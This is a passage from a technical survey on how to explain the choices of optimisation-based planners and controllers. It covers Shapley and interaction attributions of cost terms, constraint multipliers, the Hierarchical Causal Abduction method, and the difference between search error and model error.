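The first two scores differ only in what the planner does when it has no objective, and this difference changes the sign of time's share. Under the second score, the empty set also scores 1, so adding all the terms produces no overall change to divide. The third score uses the same routes and terms, and under it time counts against P.

The shares also depend on what "absent" means. So far, an absent term has had a weight of zero. If the engineer halves its weight instead, the robot takes P for every combination of full and halved terms, so there is no change to explain and all the shares are 0. Setting weights to zero can also produce objectives that nobody would use. Four of the six orders pass through an objective that contains only time or only collision before reaching P. These objectives affect the shares but reveal little about how the robot works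 in normal use.

Whether a term appears to help or harm can depend on the benchmark used to measure its effect. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), researchers retrained a small language model to use software tools, leaving out one of five reward terms each time. Removing the reward for correct arguments lowered the model's average on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised its score on another.

Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017), in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games*, also criticize the efficiency condition. They argue that it makes no sense for the importance of criteria in some general decision models, and propose a different index. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) makes a similar point about effects that belong to several players jointly, and suggests the Banzhaf value for them. This value gives equal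 weight to every set of other terms instead of to every order. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, notes that it satisfies the other classical conditions but not efficiency. With all three routes available, the Banzhaf values are 1/4 for time, 1/4 for collision and 3/4 for intrusion. They add up to 5/4, so they can't be shares of one choice.

### Reporting interactions instead of dividing them

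An explanation can also report interactions directly. For two terms $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other terms, the interaction is

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

It is positive if the terms achieve more together than separately, and negative if they are redundant. With three terms, $S$ is either empty or contains the one remaining term, and the interaction index for the pair is the average of these two cases. With only P and Q, the index is −1 for collision and intrusion and 0 for the other pairs. With R available, the results are:

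| Pair | Interaction index |
|---|---|
| Time and collision | +1/2 |
| Time and intrusion | −1/2 |
| Collision and intrusion | −1/2 |

The time and collision terms complement each other because the planner chooses Q with time alone and R with collision alone, but P with both. Neither the leave-one-out tests nor the Shapley shares show this. Research on decisions with several criteria already measures the importance of one criterion separately from the interaction between two. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020), for example, computes the Shapley index for a single criterion and another index, due to Murofushi, for a pair.

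Sensitivity analysis can also measure how the terms interact. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin to switch each term on or off, and records whether the robot takes P. Intrusion's separate effect explains 60% of the variance, and the separate effects of time and collision explain about 7% each. The remaining 27% comes from interactions. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) measures one factor's interactions as its total effect minus its separate effect. For intrusion, this is 80% minus 60%, or 20%.

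That calculation relies on the coin tosses being independent. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns the design of ground vehicles, varies the designer's preferences and examines which parts of the optimal design account for the variation in its performance. Optimisation generally makes the parts of the design depend on each other, so methods that assume independence no longer work. The paper therefore uses Shapley values as its main measure.

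*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives interacting inputs credit as a group instead of dividing it between them. In the paper's example, all three inputs of the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ change from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each input 1, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ back to 0 would lower the result by twice as much as changing $x_1$ back. *Shapley Sets* gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. Applied to P and Q, the same rule would give all the credit to collision and intrusion together. Once R is available, all three terms interact, so the rule would put them in a single group and explain only that the whole objective selected P, which is true but not very useful.

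### Comparing two plans avoids the problem, at a price

One possible objection is that none of this is necessary. P and Q differ by −6 on time, +7 on collision and +7 on intrusion. These differences add up exactly to the margin, and calculating them doesn't require an order of adding terms or a score for the empty set.

Labreuche and Fossier (2018), in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, prove a result that supports this reply. They compare two options by changing the attributes of one into those of the other, one at a time, and average the effect of each change over the possible orders. If the model is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and each term's influence is its weighted difference between the two options. The last row of the table of scores is an example.

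Their method matters more for models whose terms interact within the score. One such model rates how urgently a maritime patrol should intercept a ship. Suppose a ship's identification signal stops matching the radar and the ship speeds up towards the shore. If there was no suspicion of smuggling, these changes raise the priority by 2/3, of which the mismatch contributes 1/2 and the ship's ability to escape 1/6. If there was already strong suspicion, the priority rises by the same amount, but the mismatch contributes 1/6 and the ability to escape 1/2. The contributions swap because the mismatch adds little when the patrol already suspects smuggling. A weighted sum has no such interactions, so in a planner that uses one, they arise only when the planner compares plans and picks the one with the lowest total.

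The pairwise difference still depends on the choice of alternative. Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, use a weighted sum to choose between three cars. These are the differences in the winning BMW's favour:

| Alternative | Price | Fuel efficiency | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Toyota | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.06 |

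Safety is the only advantage over the Honda large enough to outweigh the disadvantages by itself. Fuel efficiency, safety and comfort are each enough when the comparison is with the Toyota, so there are three equally short explanations. Erwig and Kumar explain the choice by comparing it with the Honda because the Honda came second and that decision was closer.

A single row also isn't enough to predict the result of deleting terms. The comparison is exact only for the plans it includes, and without those terms the planner might choose a plan outside it.

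### Rewriting the objective without changing the plan

The same objective can often be written in several ways. If every plan keeps the same total, the planner behaves identically, but some explanations of its choice change.

**Merging terms.** Collision and intrusion could form a single "safety" term, with costs of 2, 16 and 3 on the three routes. Deleting it sends the robot along Q, so the leave-one-out test now finds that safety is decisive. Before the merger, the same test found that neither part had any effect. The Shapley shares change too:

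| Terms in the objective | Shares |
|---|---|
| Time, collision, intrusion | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Time, safety | 0, 1 |
| Time with collision, intrusion | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Time with intrusion, collision | 1, 0 |

Time loses its share when the collision and intrusion terms are grouped, although the time term is unchanged. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes how group-level attributions use only subsets that keep each group whole. The robot therefore never plans with collision but without intrusion, which was the only case in which adding time changed the choice to P.

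Building on an idea of the game theorist Guillermo Owen, Labreuche and Fossier reduce the inconsistency by averaging only over orders that keep the members of a group next to each other. With collision and intrusion in one group, time gets 0, collision 1/4 and intrusion 3/4. The shares of collision and intrusion now add up to the share that "safety" would get as a single term. But someone still has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the shares, since time would get 1/6 without this grouping.

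The Banzhaf value of two merged terms is similarly the sum of their separate values. Safety gets 1, which is 1/4 plus 3/4, but time's value still falls from 1/4 to 0.

**Splitting a term.** Suppose only P and Q are available, and the designers divide the collision cost equally between collisions with furniture and with people. Before the split, the Shapley shares were 0 for time and 1/2 each for collision and intrusion. After it, each half of the collision cost gets 1/3, intrusion still gets 1/2 and time gets −1/6. Collision's combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because it appears twice in the list. Time's share becomes negative because half of the collision advantage, 3.5 units, is enough on its own for P to be chosen but not enough to outweigh time.

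**Moving cost between terms.** The designers might decide to count bumping into office furniture as intrusion, and move 5 units of Q's collision cost to the intrusion term. Q's costs become 4, 3 and 13, and its total stays at 20. The differences from P are now −6, +2 and +12. Deleting intrusion now makes the robot switch to Q, which it did not do before the move, and all the Shapley credit goes to intrusion.

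Adding a constant to one term, such as a loading time that is the same for every route, changes the cost shares, as in the earlier example. The constant cancels in every comparison between routes, so the differences, deletion tests and Shapley shares stay the same.

**Adding shaping rewards.** Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that shaping rewards leave a learning agent's best policy unchanged if each one is the difference in a "potential" $\Phi$ between two successive states. Without discounting, the rewards along a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$ add up to

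$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Everything between the first and last states cancels, so all paths with the same start and end get the same total. With a discount factor, each added reward is $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and the intermediate states still cancel in the discounted sum. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the result to all reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

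Such rewards can mislead anyone who looks at only part of a path. Suppose the delivery robot incurs an extra penalty of 5 units when it turns left at the first junction and gets the units back when it leaves the second. The total for every route is unchanged. But if we look only at the first step, the robot seems to turn right partly to avoid the penalty. Explanations that split a value by time can give the same impression, but the shaping term's difference between complete routes is 0.

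Designers can also check shaping rewards by comparing their component values across actions. If the rewards cancel exactly, these values should be equal for every action in a given state. In Lunar Lander, the shaping components dominated some of the agent's choices, so either the rewards did not cancel over the agent's discounted future or the learned values were inaccurate.

The effects of these changes on the main methods are:

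| Change | Cost shares | Term-by-term difference | Leave-one-out test | Shapley shares for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge terms | Add up | Adds up | Can change | Can change |
| Move cost between terms | Change | Changes | Can change | Can change |
| Add a constant to one term | Change | Same | Same | Same |
| Add shaping that cancels | Can change | Same | Same | Same |

Term-by-term differences are the most stable of the methods that compare plans, but they still depend on which costs the designers grouped into each term.

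There is evidence that people could exploit this kind of dependence. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs. It considers a vendor whose model uses a protected characteristic such as race, and an auditor who checks the model's SHAP values. The vendor can make the characteristic look less important by changing how the data encode it. A follow-up, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), found a more limited effect. Grouping numerical inputs into ranges changed the SHAP values but hardly changed the ranking of the inputs. Both papers concern the inputs to learned models, so they don't show how often regrouping a planner's costs would mislead an auditor.

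### Measurements of interaction

The route results were calculated from invented numbers. They show that redundancy can hide a term's effect, but not that it often does in working planners. The planner experiments described so far mostly deleted or reweighted one term at a time, which can't detect redundancy. Barron and Zhang's confirmation test also removed a single term.

The closest evidence comes from Said and colleagues' driving planner, which failed only when lateral safety had a low weight and the lane centre had a high one. This suggests that the two terms interact but doesn't establish it.

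The planner of Hu and colleagues takes about 0.1 seconds per run, so such tests would be quick. Its eight terms form 28 pairs, and deleting each pair in turn would take about 3 seconds. Testing every combination of terms would take about 25 seconds.

Researchers who train agents have published more tests of this kind, although retraining an agent is not the same as rerunning a planner. The clearest case of redundancy is in *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023). One reward term encouraged a simulated robot to move forward, and another came from a symbolic description of walking. With either term deleted, the robot eventually walked about as far as with both, but it took much longer to learn.

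In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), researchers added reward terms to a currency-trading agent one at a time. The agent's results worsened at first, recovered, slipped again and were best with the complete reward. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the terms interact, but results would also rise and fall if some terms helped and others did harm independently. Adding the terms in a single order measures each term's effect only once, and detecting an interaction requires measuring the same term's effect with and without another.

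*Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators* (2026) reports the effects of removing terms from the reward used to train a model that designs plasmids, small loops of DNA. With the full reward, 66.9% of the model's designs passed quality checks. Removing a bonus for placing genetic elements in the right order lowered the rate to 19.8%, while removing a penalty for repeated sequences raised it to 72.2%. When the researchers made the model's sampling more random, the full reward performed better than every version with a term removed, at 78.3%. Whether the repetition penalty appeared to help therefore depended on how random the sampling was, which is not part of the reward.

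The researchers also trained the model with one term at a time. Only 2.4% of designs passed with the reward for coding sequences and 34.7% with the reward for length. From this, they conclude that the terms work synergistically. These figures don't establish synergy, because a model trained on one of several useful terms would do worse than one trained on all of them even if the effects added up. A direct test of synergy between two terms needs results with both, with each one alone, and with neither.

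## Constraints that shape a plan without appearing in the sum

Constraints, like cost terms, can determine which plan a planner chooses. They never appear in a breakdown of costs because they rule plans out instead of adding to their cost, and deleting or reweighting cost terms leaves them unchanged.

Tripling the weight on time makes the delivery robot switch from P to Q, with totals of 32 for P, 28 for Q and 39 for R. Suppose the building's manager then sets an intrusion limit of 5. Q has an intrusion cost of 8, so the robot goes back to P. Q's total is still 4 units lower than P's, so the term-by-term differences between them can't explain the choice. P's total is 7 units lower than that of R, the only other permitted route, and time accounts for 6 of those units. An engineer who looked only at this comparison would conclude that the robot chose P because it was fast, even though Q is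 faster and was excluded only by the intrusion limit.

### Acting on a forecast

Constraints are especially easy to overlook in model predictive control (MPC), a common way to run factories, buildings and robots. As Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, an MPC controller repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the current state and update the forecasts.
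2. Find the best sequence of actions over a fixed period ahead, subject to the constraints.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Measure the new state, move the period forward and plan again.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse with an upper limit of 25 °C. The temperature is 22 °C, but without cooling, the forecast sunshine would raise it to 28 °C in 45 minutes (three 15-minute steps). The controller therefore starts cooling now. The chosen plan keeps the temperature within the limit, so neither the current reading nor the plan's cost shows that the greenhouse would otherwise overheat. If the objective counts only energy, the cost breakdown shows only the energy used for cooling, which is a reason not to cool.

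A planner that waits until it reaches a limit may act too late to stay within it. In an example from Lee, a cart moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.25 metres to stop, so if it is only 0.15 metres from its safety boundary, no permitted action can keep it from crossing.

An explanation also has to use the forecast the controller had when it acted. The later actions in its plan are only predictions, which the controller may replace at the next step.

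### Constraint multipliers

A constraint multiplier, or shadow price, is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if a constraint were slightly relaxed. Lee illustrates it with a planner that minimises $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$. The best permitted value is $x = 1$, with a cost of 1. Raising the limit to 1.01 lowers the cost to 0.9801, a fall of about 0.02. The cost falls about twice as much as the limit rises, so the multiplier is 2.

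Multipliers come from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. For an objective $J$ and constraints written as $g_j(x) \le 0$, with multipliers $\lambda_j$, these are

$$\nabla J(x) + \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla g_j(x) = 0, \qquad g_j(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_j\, g_j(x) = 0$$

In words:

- The slope of the objective and the slopes of the constraints, multiplied by their multipliers, cancel out.
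- The plan satisfies every constraint.
- No multiplier is negative, because relaxing a limit can't make the best cost worse.
- A constraint has a multiplier of zero unless the plan is exactly at its limit, in which case the constraint is called active.

In the example, the objective has a slope of −2 at $x = 1$ and the constraint has a slope of 1, so the multiplier has to be 2. At a smooth optimum with no active constraints, the slopes of the cost terms sum to zero, as described in the previous section. When a constraint is active, they leave a remainder, and the multiplier times the constraint's slope cancels it.

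Multipliers have units, such as dollars per degree or dollars per kilowatt, so the multipliers of different constraints are not directly comparable. Multipliers also double if every weight doubles, as term-by-term differences do.

*Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) uses multipliers to explain controllers in refineries and chemical plants. These controllers can have dozens of inputs, such as steam flow, and an even larger number of measurements, such as product purity, to keep within limits. Operators may switch off the whole controller if nobody can tell them why it is cutting the feed rate.

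Their method divides the multiplier of each active limit among the inputs the controller can still adjust. Input $i$ contributes its cost multiplied by how far it must move per unit change in the limited quantity. In one example, two inputs contribute −81.4 and +25.1 to a multiplier of about −56.2. The multiplier's sign shows whether the quantity is at its upper or lower limit. The method then pairs each limit with a different input to show which one the controller is mainly using to hold it. If steam normally controls purity but is now paired with the pressure drop in a distillation column, an operator might suspect that the column is flooding.

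The contributions add up exactly, but the pairings are partly a matter of choice. Siang and O'Connor show that a change in costs can alter the pairings even when the controller's targets stay the same. They chose their scaling method because it gave the pairings that made the most engineering sense, and they acknowledge that no accepted standard exists for checking pairings.

### When multipliers are ambiguous or zero

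Redundant constraints cause the same difficulty as redundant cost terms. Suppose a planner minimises $x$ subject to $x \ge 0$ and $2x \ge 0$, which are the same limit written twice. Lee shows that any non-negative multipliers with $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 1$ satisfy the KKT conditions. For example, $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ could be $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1/2)$. Deleting either constraint alone does not change the plan.

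Multipliers are unique if the slopes of the active constraints are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. *Criticality of Lagrange Multipliers in Variational Systems* (2018) discusses a weaker condition that holds exactly when the multipliers are unique.

Multipliers are also less informative when the problem isn't convex. In a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, and its objective value is no higher than the same mixture of theirs. Any plan that satisfies the KKT conditions is then the best one. Without convexity, the conditions can also hold at a plan that is better only than its close neighbours, or even at the worst plan. For example, if a planner minimises the horizontal position of a point on a circle, the conditions hold at both the leftmost point, which is the best, and the rightmost, which is the worst.

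Even at the best plan, a multiplier describes only the effect of a small change in the limit. The delivery robot chooses P because of its intrusion limit of 5, but raising the limit to 6 or 7 changes nothing, so the rate at which the cost falls is zero. At 8, the robot switches to Q and the cost drops from 32 to 28. P's intrusion cost is only 1, so the constraint isn't even active in that plan.

For discrete choices like this, *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) looks for conflicts between constraints instead. It turns the user's question into an extra constraint, such as "take Q", and requires the new plan to have an objective value no worse than the original's. If no such plan exists, it finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would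 leave the rest of the set compatible.

When the weight on time is tripled, "take Q" conflicts with the intrusion limit. With the original weights, the objective is 20 for Q and 12 for P, so "take Q" has two minimal conflicts, one with the intrusion limit and one with the requirement that the plan's objective value be no more than 12. The explanation for rejecting Q is therefore either the limit or the objective, depending on which conflict is used. The solver returns only one minimal conflict, though the number of them can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, as Lera-Leri and colleagues note.

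Sometimes the objective plays no part in the answer. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, describe a student who asks why a six-semester degree plan doesn't put a basic programming course in semester 4, which is in spring. A compulsory course runs only in autumn and requires one of two spring courses, both of which require the basic course. Starting in semester 4 would delay the spring course until semester 6, leaving no autumn semester for the compulsory one. No comparison of costs could have explained this. (In this version of the method, a language model writes the explanation from the conflict that the solver finds.)

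### Hard limits and penalties

Designers often replace a hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it, so the planner can return a plan even if it can't stay within every limit. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) relaxes most limits this way but keeps the limits on the next control input hard, because they usually reflect what the equipment can physically do.

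A penalty is part of the sum, so it might seem easier to explain. These are the results of minimising $(x-2)^2$ with different ways of discouraging values above 1:

| Limit or penalty | Best $x$ | $(x-2)^2$ | Penalty cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 per unit of excess | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 per unit of excess | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 99 times the squared excess | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

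Deleting the limit or penalty moves $x$ to 2 in every case. The penalty of 1 per unit adds the most to the sum but changes the plan the least. The penalty of 3 per unit adds nothing because it keeps $x$ within the limit. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) explains that a penalty per unit of excess gives the same plan as a hard limit if its weight is at least as large as the limit's multiplier, which is 2 here.

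The penalty shows up when the plan is compared with an alternative that exceeds the limit. If the penalty is 3 per unit of excess, choosing $x = 2$ would reduce the main term by 1 but add 3 in penalties. If the limit is hard, the same comparison shows only the reduction in the main term, as it did for route Q.

A solver doesn't return a multiplier for a penalty written directly into the objective, but the penalty's slope can give similar information. In the last row of the table, the slope is 1.98, close to the hard limit's multiplier of 2, even though the penalty makes up only 1% of the objective's value.

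### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

Naagarajan and colleagues developed Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA) to explain individual actions of MPC controllers. It needs access to the controller's objective, constraints and forecasts, and it uses three sources of evidence:

- **Optimisation.** The solver's multipliers show which hard constraints are active.
- **Physics.** A graph records how things affect each other, for example that sunshine raises the temperature and ventilation lowers it.
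- **History.** A statistical method called PCMCI searches three months of data for delayed effects, such as heating that follows a drop in outdoor temperature two hours earlier.

The program tests five possible reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the evidence supports:

1. **Safety.** A constraint is active, and relaxing it changes the action and leads to a violation.
2. **Optimisation.** More than 70% of the alternative actions tested would break a constraint.
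3. **Prediction.** Doing nothing would lead to a violation later.
4. **Economics.** The action saves more than 5% of the cost.
5. **History.** More than half of the action's usual causes are present.

A language model, GPT-4o, then turns the result into text. It doesn't choose the reason.

The safety test is a leave-one-out test for constraints. If the program removes the 25 °C limit and the controller no longer cools the greenhouse, the limit was necessary for that decision. Like other leave-one-out tests, the test can miss redundant causes. For example, the limit applies at every future step, so if the program relaxes it at only one step, the limit at the next step may still require almost the same cooling.

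The prediction test is weaker because it can show that an action prevents a violation, but not that the controller chose it for that reason. A controller might heat a building early because electricity is cheap, and happen to prevent a cold morning too. If the evidence supports both safety and economics, the program gives safety as the main reason only because it tests safety first.

When several constraints are active, the program has to choose which one to test. The paper gives two rules. The first picks the constraint with the largest multiplier, and the second divides each multiplier by a threshold for its type of constraint before picking the largest. The thresholds for the building system are $10^{-6}$ for temperature and $10^{-7}$ for power. If the multipliers were 0.5 for temperature and 0.1 for power, the first rule would pick temperature and the second would pick power.

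The greenhouse needs a different procedure because its comfort limits are penalties. The program ranks the penalties by their slopes at the current state, then removes them one at a time and replans. But a preventive action often begins while the temperature is still comfortable and the penalty has little or no slope, so the ranking is little help.

In one example, the greenhouse is at 21.9 °C at 07:45 and the controller turns the heating to 70%. The predicted temperature at 10:30 is 20.2 °C with heating and 17.5 °C without it. According to the explanation, the heating kept the greenhouse comfortable and stopped it from approaching "the hard safety limit" of 18 °C. But in the paper's description of this controller, 18 °C is only the lower end of the comfort range, and the hard limit is 14 °C. The heating did prevent a penalty, but the explanation overstates how close the greenhouse was to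 being unsafe.

### Accuracy scores and expert ratings

Naagarajan and colleagues tested HCA on a simulated greenhouse, a building's energy system and a benchmark chemical process. They compared it with methods such as LIME, which fits simple models to nearby cases. The main measure was answer correctness, which scores an explanation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference explanation based on human annotations. These are the scores for HCA, LIME and versions of HCA with one source of evidence removed:

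| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| HCA without physics | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| HCA without history | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| HCA without optimisation | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |

The 32 to 37% loss of accuracy that the paper's summary reports for removing any source applies only to the greenhouse. In the building, the losses were 35 to 49%. In the chemical process, removing physics or optimisation lowered the score by less than 4%, and removing history raised it by 2%. HCA did almost as well there without multipliers, so the scores don't support the researchers' suggestion that multipliers alone capture the chemical process well.

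Calibrating the multiplier thresholds separately for each system raised the scores to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical process. The paper presents this as an improvement from 0.478 to about 0.88, but 0.478 is the greenhouse score, and the greenhouse's comfort limits have no multipliers to calibrate. The tests that removed one source used the uncalibrated version, so they don't show which sources matter after calibration.

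Answer correctness combines similarity in meaning with overlap in factual statements. A high score shows that an explanation resembles what the annotators considered correct, but not that they were right about the controller or that relaxing the constraint named in the explanation would change the action. An explanation that names the wrong limit could also gain partial credit for discussing forecasts and limits in general. The researchers report a correlation of 0.78 with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared by two texts, as evidence that the measure is valid. But this correlation could equally mean that answer correctness depends heavily on wording.

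The results also depended on what wrote the explanations. In 67 greenhouse scenarios, the precision of the top-ranked cause was 0.71 with a fixed template and 0.90 with GPT-4o, although both used the same evidence.

HCA often failed in the situation it was designed for. Naagarajan and colleagues report that it misclassified preventive actions as reactions to current conditions at rates of up to 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. They attribute this partly to rare events. If a cold snap comes only once a month, three months of data contain too few examples to link the forecast with the heating.

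Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) also rated the explanations. Their average ratings out of 5 were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. They agreed little about accuracy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In direct comparisons, they preferred HCA to LIME 68% of the time for identifying the root cause and 65% of the time for explaining the timing of an action. These preferences suggest that engineers want explanations that mention constraints and forecasts. The ratings can't establish that HCA identified the right constraint, because the experts agreed so little about accuracy.

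## Plans chosen by a search that can miss better ones

The objective and the constraints determine which plan is best, but a planner may return a different plan because its search never found the best one. Suppose the delivery robot's building also has a route S (replacing the S of earlier examples), with costs of 7 for time, 2 for collision and 2 for intrusion. S is better than P because its total is 11 and P's is 12, but the robot returned P because its search never examined S.

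| Comparison | Time | Collision | Intrusion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q minus P | −6 | +7 | +7 | 8 |
| S minus P | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The comparison with Q is still correct, because P is better than Q by 8 units for the same reasons as before. But it no longer explains why the robot took P, since S is better than Q by even more. Comparing P with S gives a negative margin, which means S is better under the objective. The robot took P because the search did not find S, and no objective term explains that.

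A missed plan also distorts the leave-one-out test:

| Deleted term | P | Q | R | S | Best plan | Plan if the search misses S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 15 | 11 | S | P |
| Time | 2 | 16 | 3 | 4 | P | P |
| Collision | 11 | 12 | 15 | 9 | S | P |
| Intrusion | 11 | 12 | 12 | 9 | S | P |

With an exact search, deleting the time term would make the robot switch from S to P, so the choice of S depends on time. A search that always misses S returns P in every row, so an engineer would wrongly conclude that time has no effect.

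A search that finds S only sometimes can cause the opposite mistake. It might miss S with the full objective and then find it after the engineer deletes the collision term. The engineer would conclude that the collision term had kept the robot off S, although S was already the better route under the full objective. If each run has a 30% chance of finding S, the two runs return different plans 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though deleting the collision term does not change which plan is best.

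If the search misses S, the weight thresholds are also wrong. The robot then appears to switch from P to Q when the weight on time rises above 7/3 times its original value. The best route is actually P when the weight is below 2/3 of its original value, S when it is between 2/3 and 4 times that value, and Q when it is higher.

### How a sampling search settles on a plan

Many robot planners use the cross-entropy method. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, study its use with world models, which are learned models that predict what follows from a sequence of actions. Each plan is a list of numbers, such as the robot's movements at successive moments. The method has five steps:

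1. Choose a starting distribution, usually a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for each number in the plan.
2. Sample a batch of plans, use the model to predict what each would lead to, and calculate their costs.
3. Keep the cheapest plans in the batch, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then return the mean of the last elites.

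For one task in the study, the planner samples 300 plans, keeps 30 and repeats the process 30 times. It therefore scores 9,000 plans before the robot moves. The plan it returns depends on all of these settings:

$$p = \text{Search}(J, M, D_0, N, K, T, \omega)$$

Here $J$ is the objective, $M$ is the model, $D_0$ is the starting distribution, $N$ is the batch size, $K$ is the number of elites, $T$ is the number of repetitions, and $\omega$ is the seed that fixes the random samples. Attributing the plan to objective terms covers only $J$.

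The starting distribution alone can determine the outcome. Suppose a single number describes each route, with routes like P near 0 and routes like S just above 4. If the starting distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any of the first 300 samples is above 4 is only about 1%. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance is 99.9%, but only about 7 of the 300 samples would be above 4. If all 7 became elites alongside 23 routes like P, the new mean would still be much closer to P than to S.

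The search budget and the stopping rule also affect which plan is chosen. A larger batch is more likely to include a route like S, but extra repetitions may not help, because the distribution usually narrows around the plans already found. Stopping earlier or later can change the plan, as with Hu and colleagues' driving planner.

A planner that returns the mean may return a plan that the search never scored. That plan's cost needn't be the average of the elites' costs, as the earlier example of paths round an obstacle showed. An explanation should therefore report costs calculated for the returned plan itself.

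### Search error and model error

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem earlier. A translation program scores possible translations and looks for the highest-scoring one. *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2001) points out that typical programs can examine only some of the possibilities and may miss good ones. The paper compares a standard search with a fast greedy search and a slow search that always finds the highest-scoring translation.

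A later survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), defines the two ways such a program can fail. In a search error, the program doesn't find the translation that its model scores highest. In a model error, the model gives a worse translation a higher score than a better one.

The two errors can partly cancel out. Beam search, the usual method for translation, keeps a limited number of partial translations at each step, as Chen and colleagues' drone planner does with partial plans. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) compared it with an exact search, which was guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation but was too slow for practical use. Beam search missed that translation for more than half of the sentences. But the highest-scoring translation was often empty, so the search errors prevented a more serious mistake. *Neural Machine Translation* reports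 that an English-German system translated best when the search kept 10 partial translations. When it kept more, the translations became too short.

A stronger search therefore shows which plans score best under an objective, but those may not be the plans its designers want. If the robot's intrusion penalties are badly chosen, route S could be worse than P in practice despite its lower total.

Yin and colleagues adapt the distinction to planning. They measure how often a robot fails at its task, and ask how many of those failures another search could have avoided. Let $F(M,A)$ be the failure rate of planner $A$ with model $M$, which here includes the model's cost function. Let $\Pi(M,B)$ be the set of planners that choose plans using only the costs (or cost gradients) that the model gives to candidates within a budget $B$. The two kinds of error for the original planner $A_0$ are then

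$$E_{\text{model}} = \inf_{A \in \Pi(M,B)} F(M,A), \qquad E_{\text{search}} = F(M,A_0) - E_{\text{model}}$$

The symbol inf stands for the lowest failure rate that planners in the set can reach or approach. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would mean trying every possible planner. But any other planner $A_1$ in the set gives a bound:

$$E_{\text{search}} \ge F(M,A_0) - F(M,A_1)$$

If $A_1$ fails less often with the same model, cost and budget, the model didn't make those extra failures inevitable. The bound holds regardless of why $A_1$ does better, and an even better planner can only raise it.

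The set excludes simulators, trained policies and hand-written controllers, because they contain knowledge of the task that the model lacks. Without this restriction, a planner could ignore the model and reach the goal by other means, which would make every failure look like a search error. (The definition also counts failures caused by plans that exploit errors in a learned cost, which the next section discusses.)

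The delivery robot's choice of P is a search error in the machine translation sense, because the search missed S, which has a lower total. Yin and colleagues' definition concerns failed tasks, so the choice would count as a search error under it only if the robot failed to deliver the package.

### Changing only how the planner samples actions

Yin and colleagues tested three published world models: DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs. The models use an image-recognition network's encoding of a scene to predict how the scene will develop. The planner's objective is the distance between the encodings of the predicted scene and a picture of the goal. The tasks were Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze.

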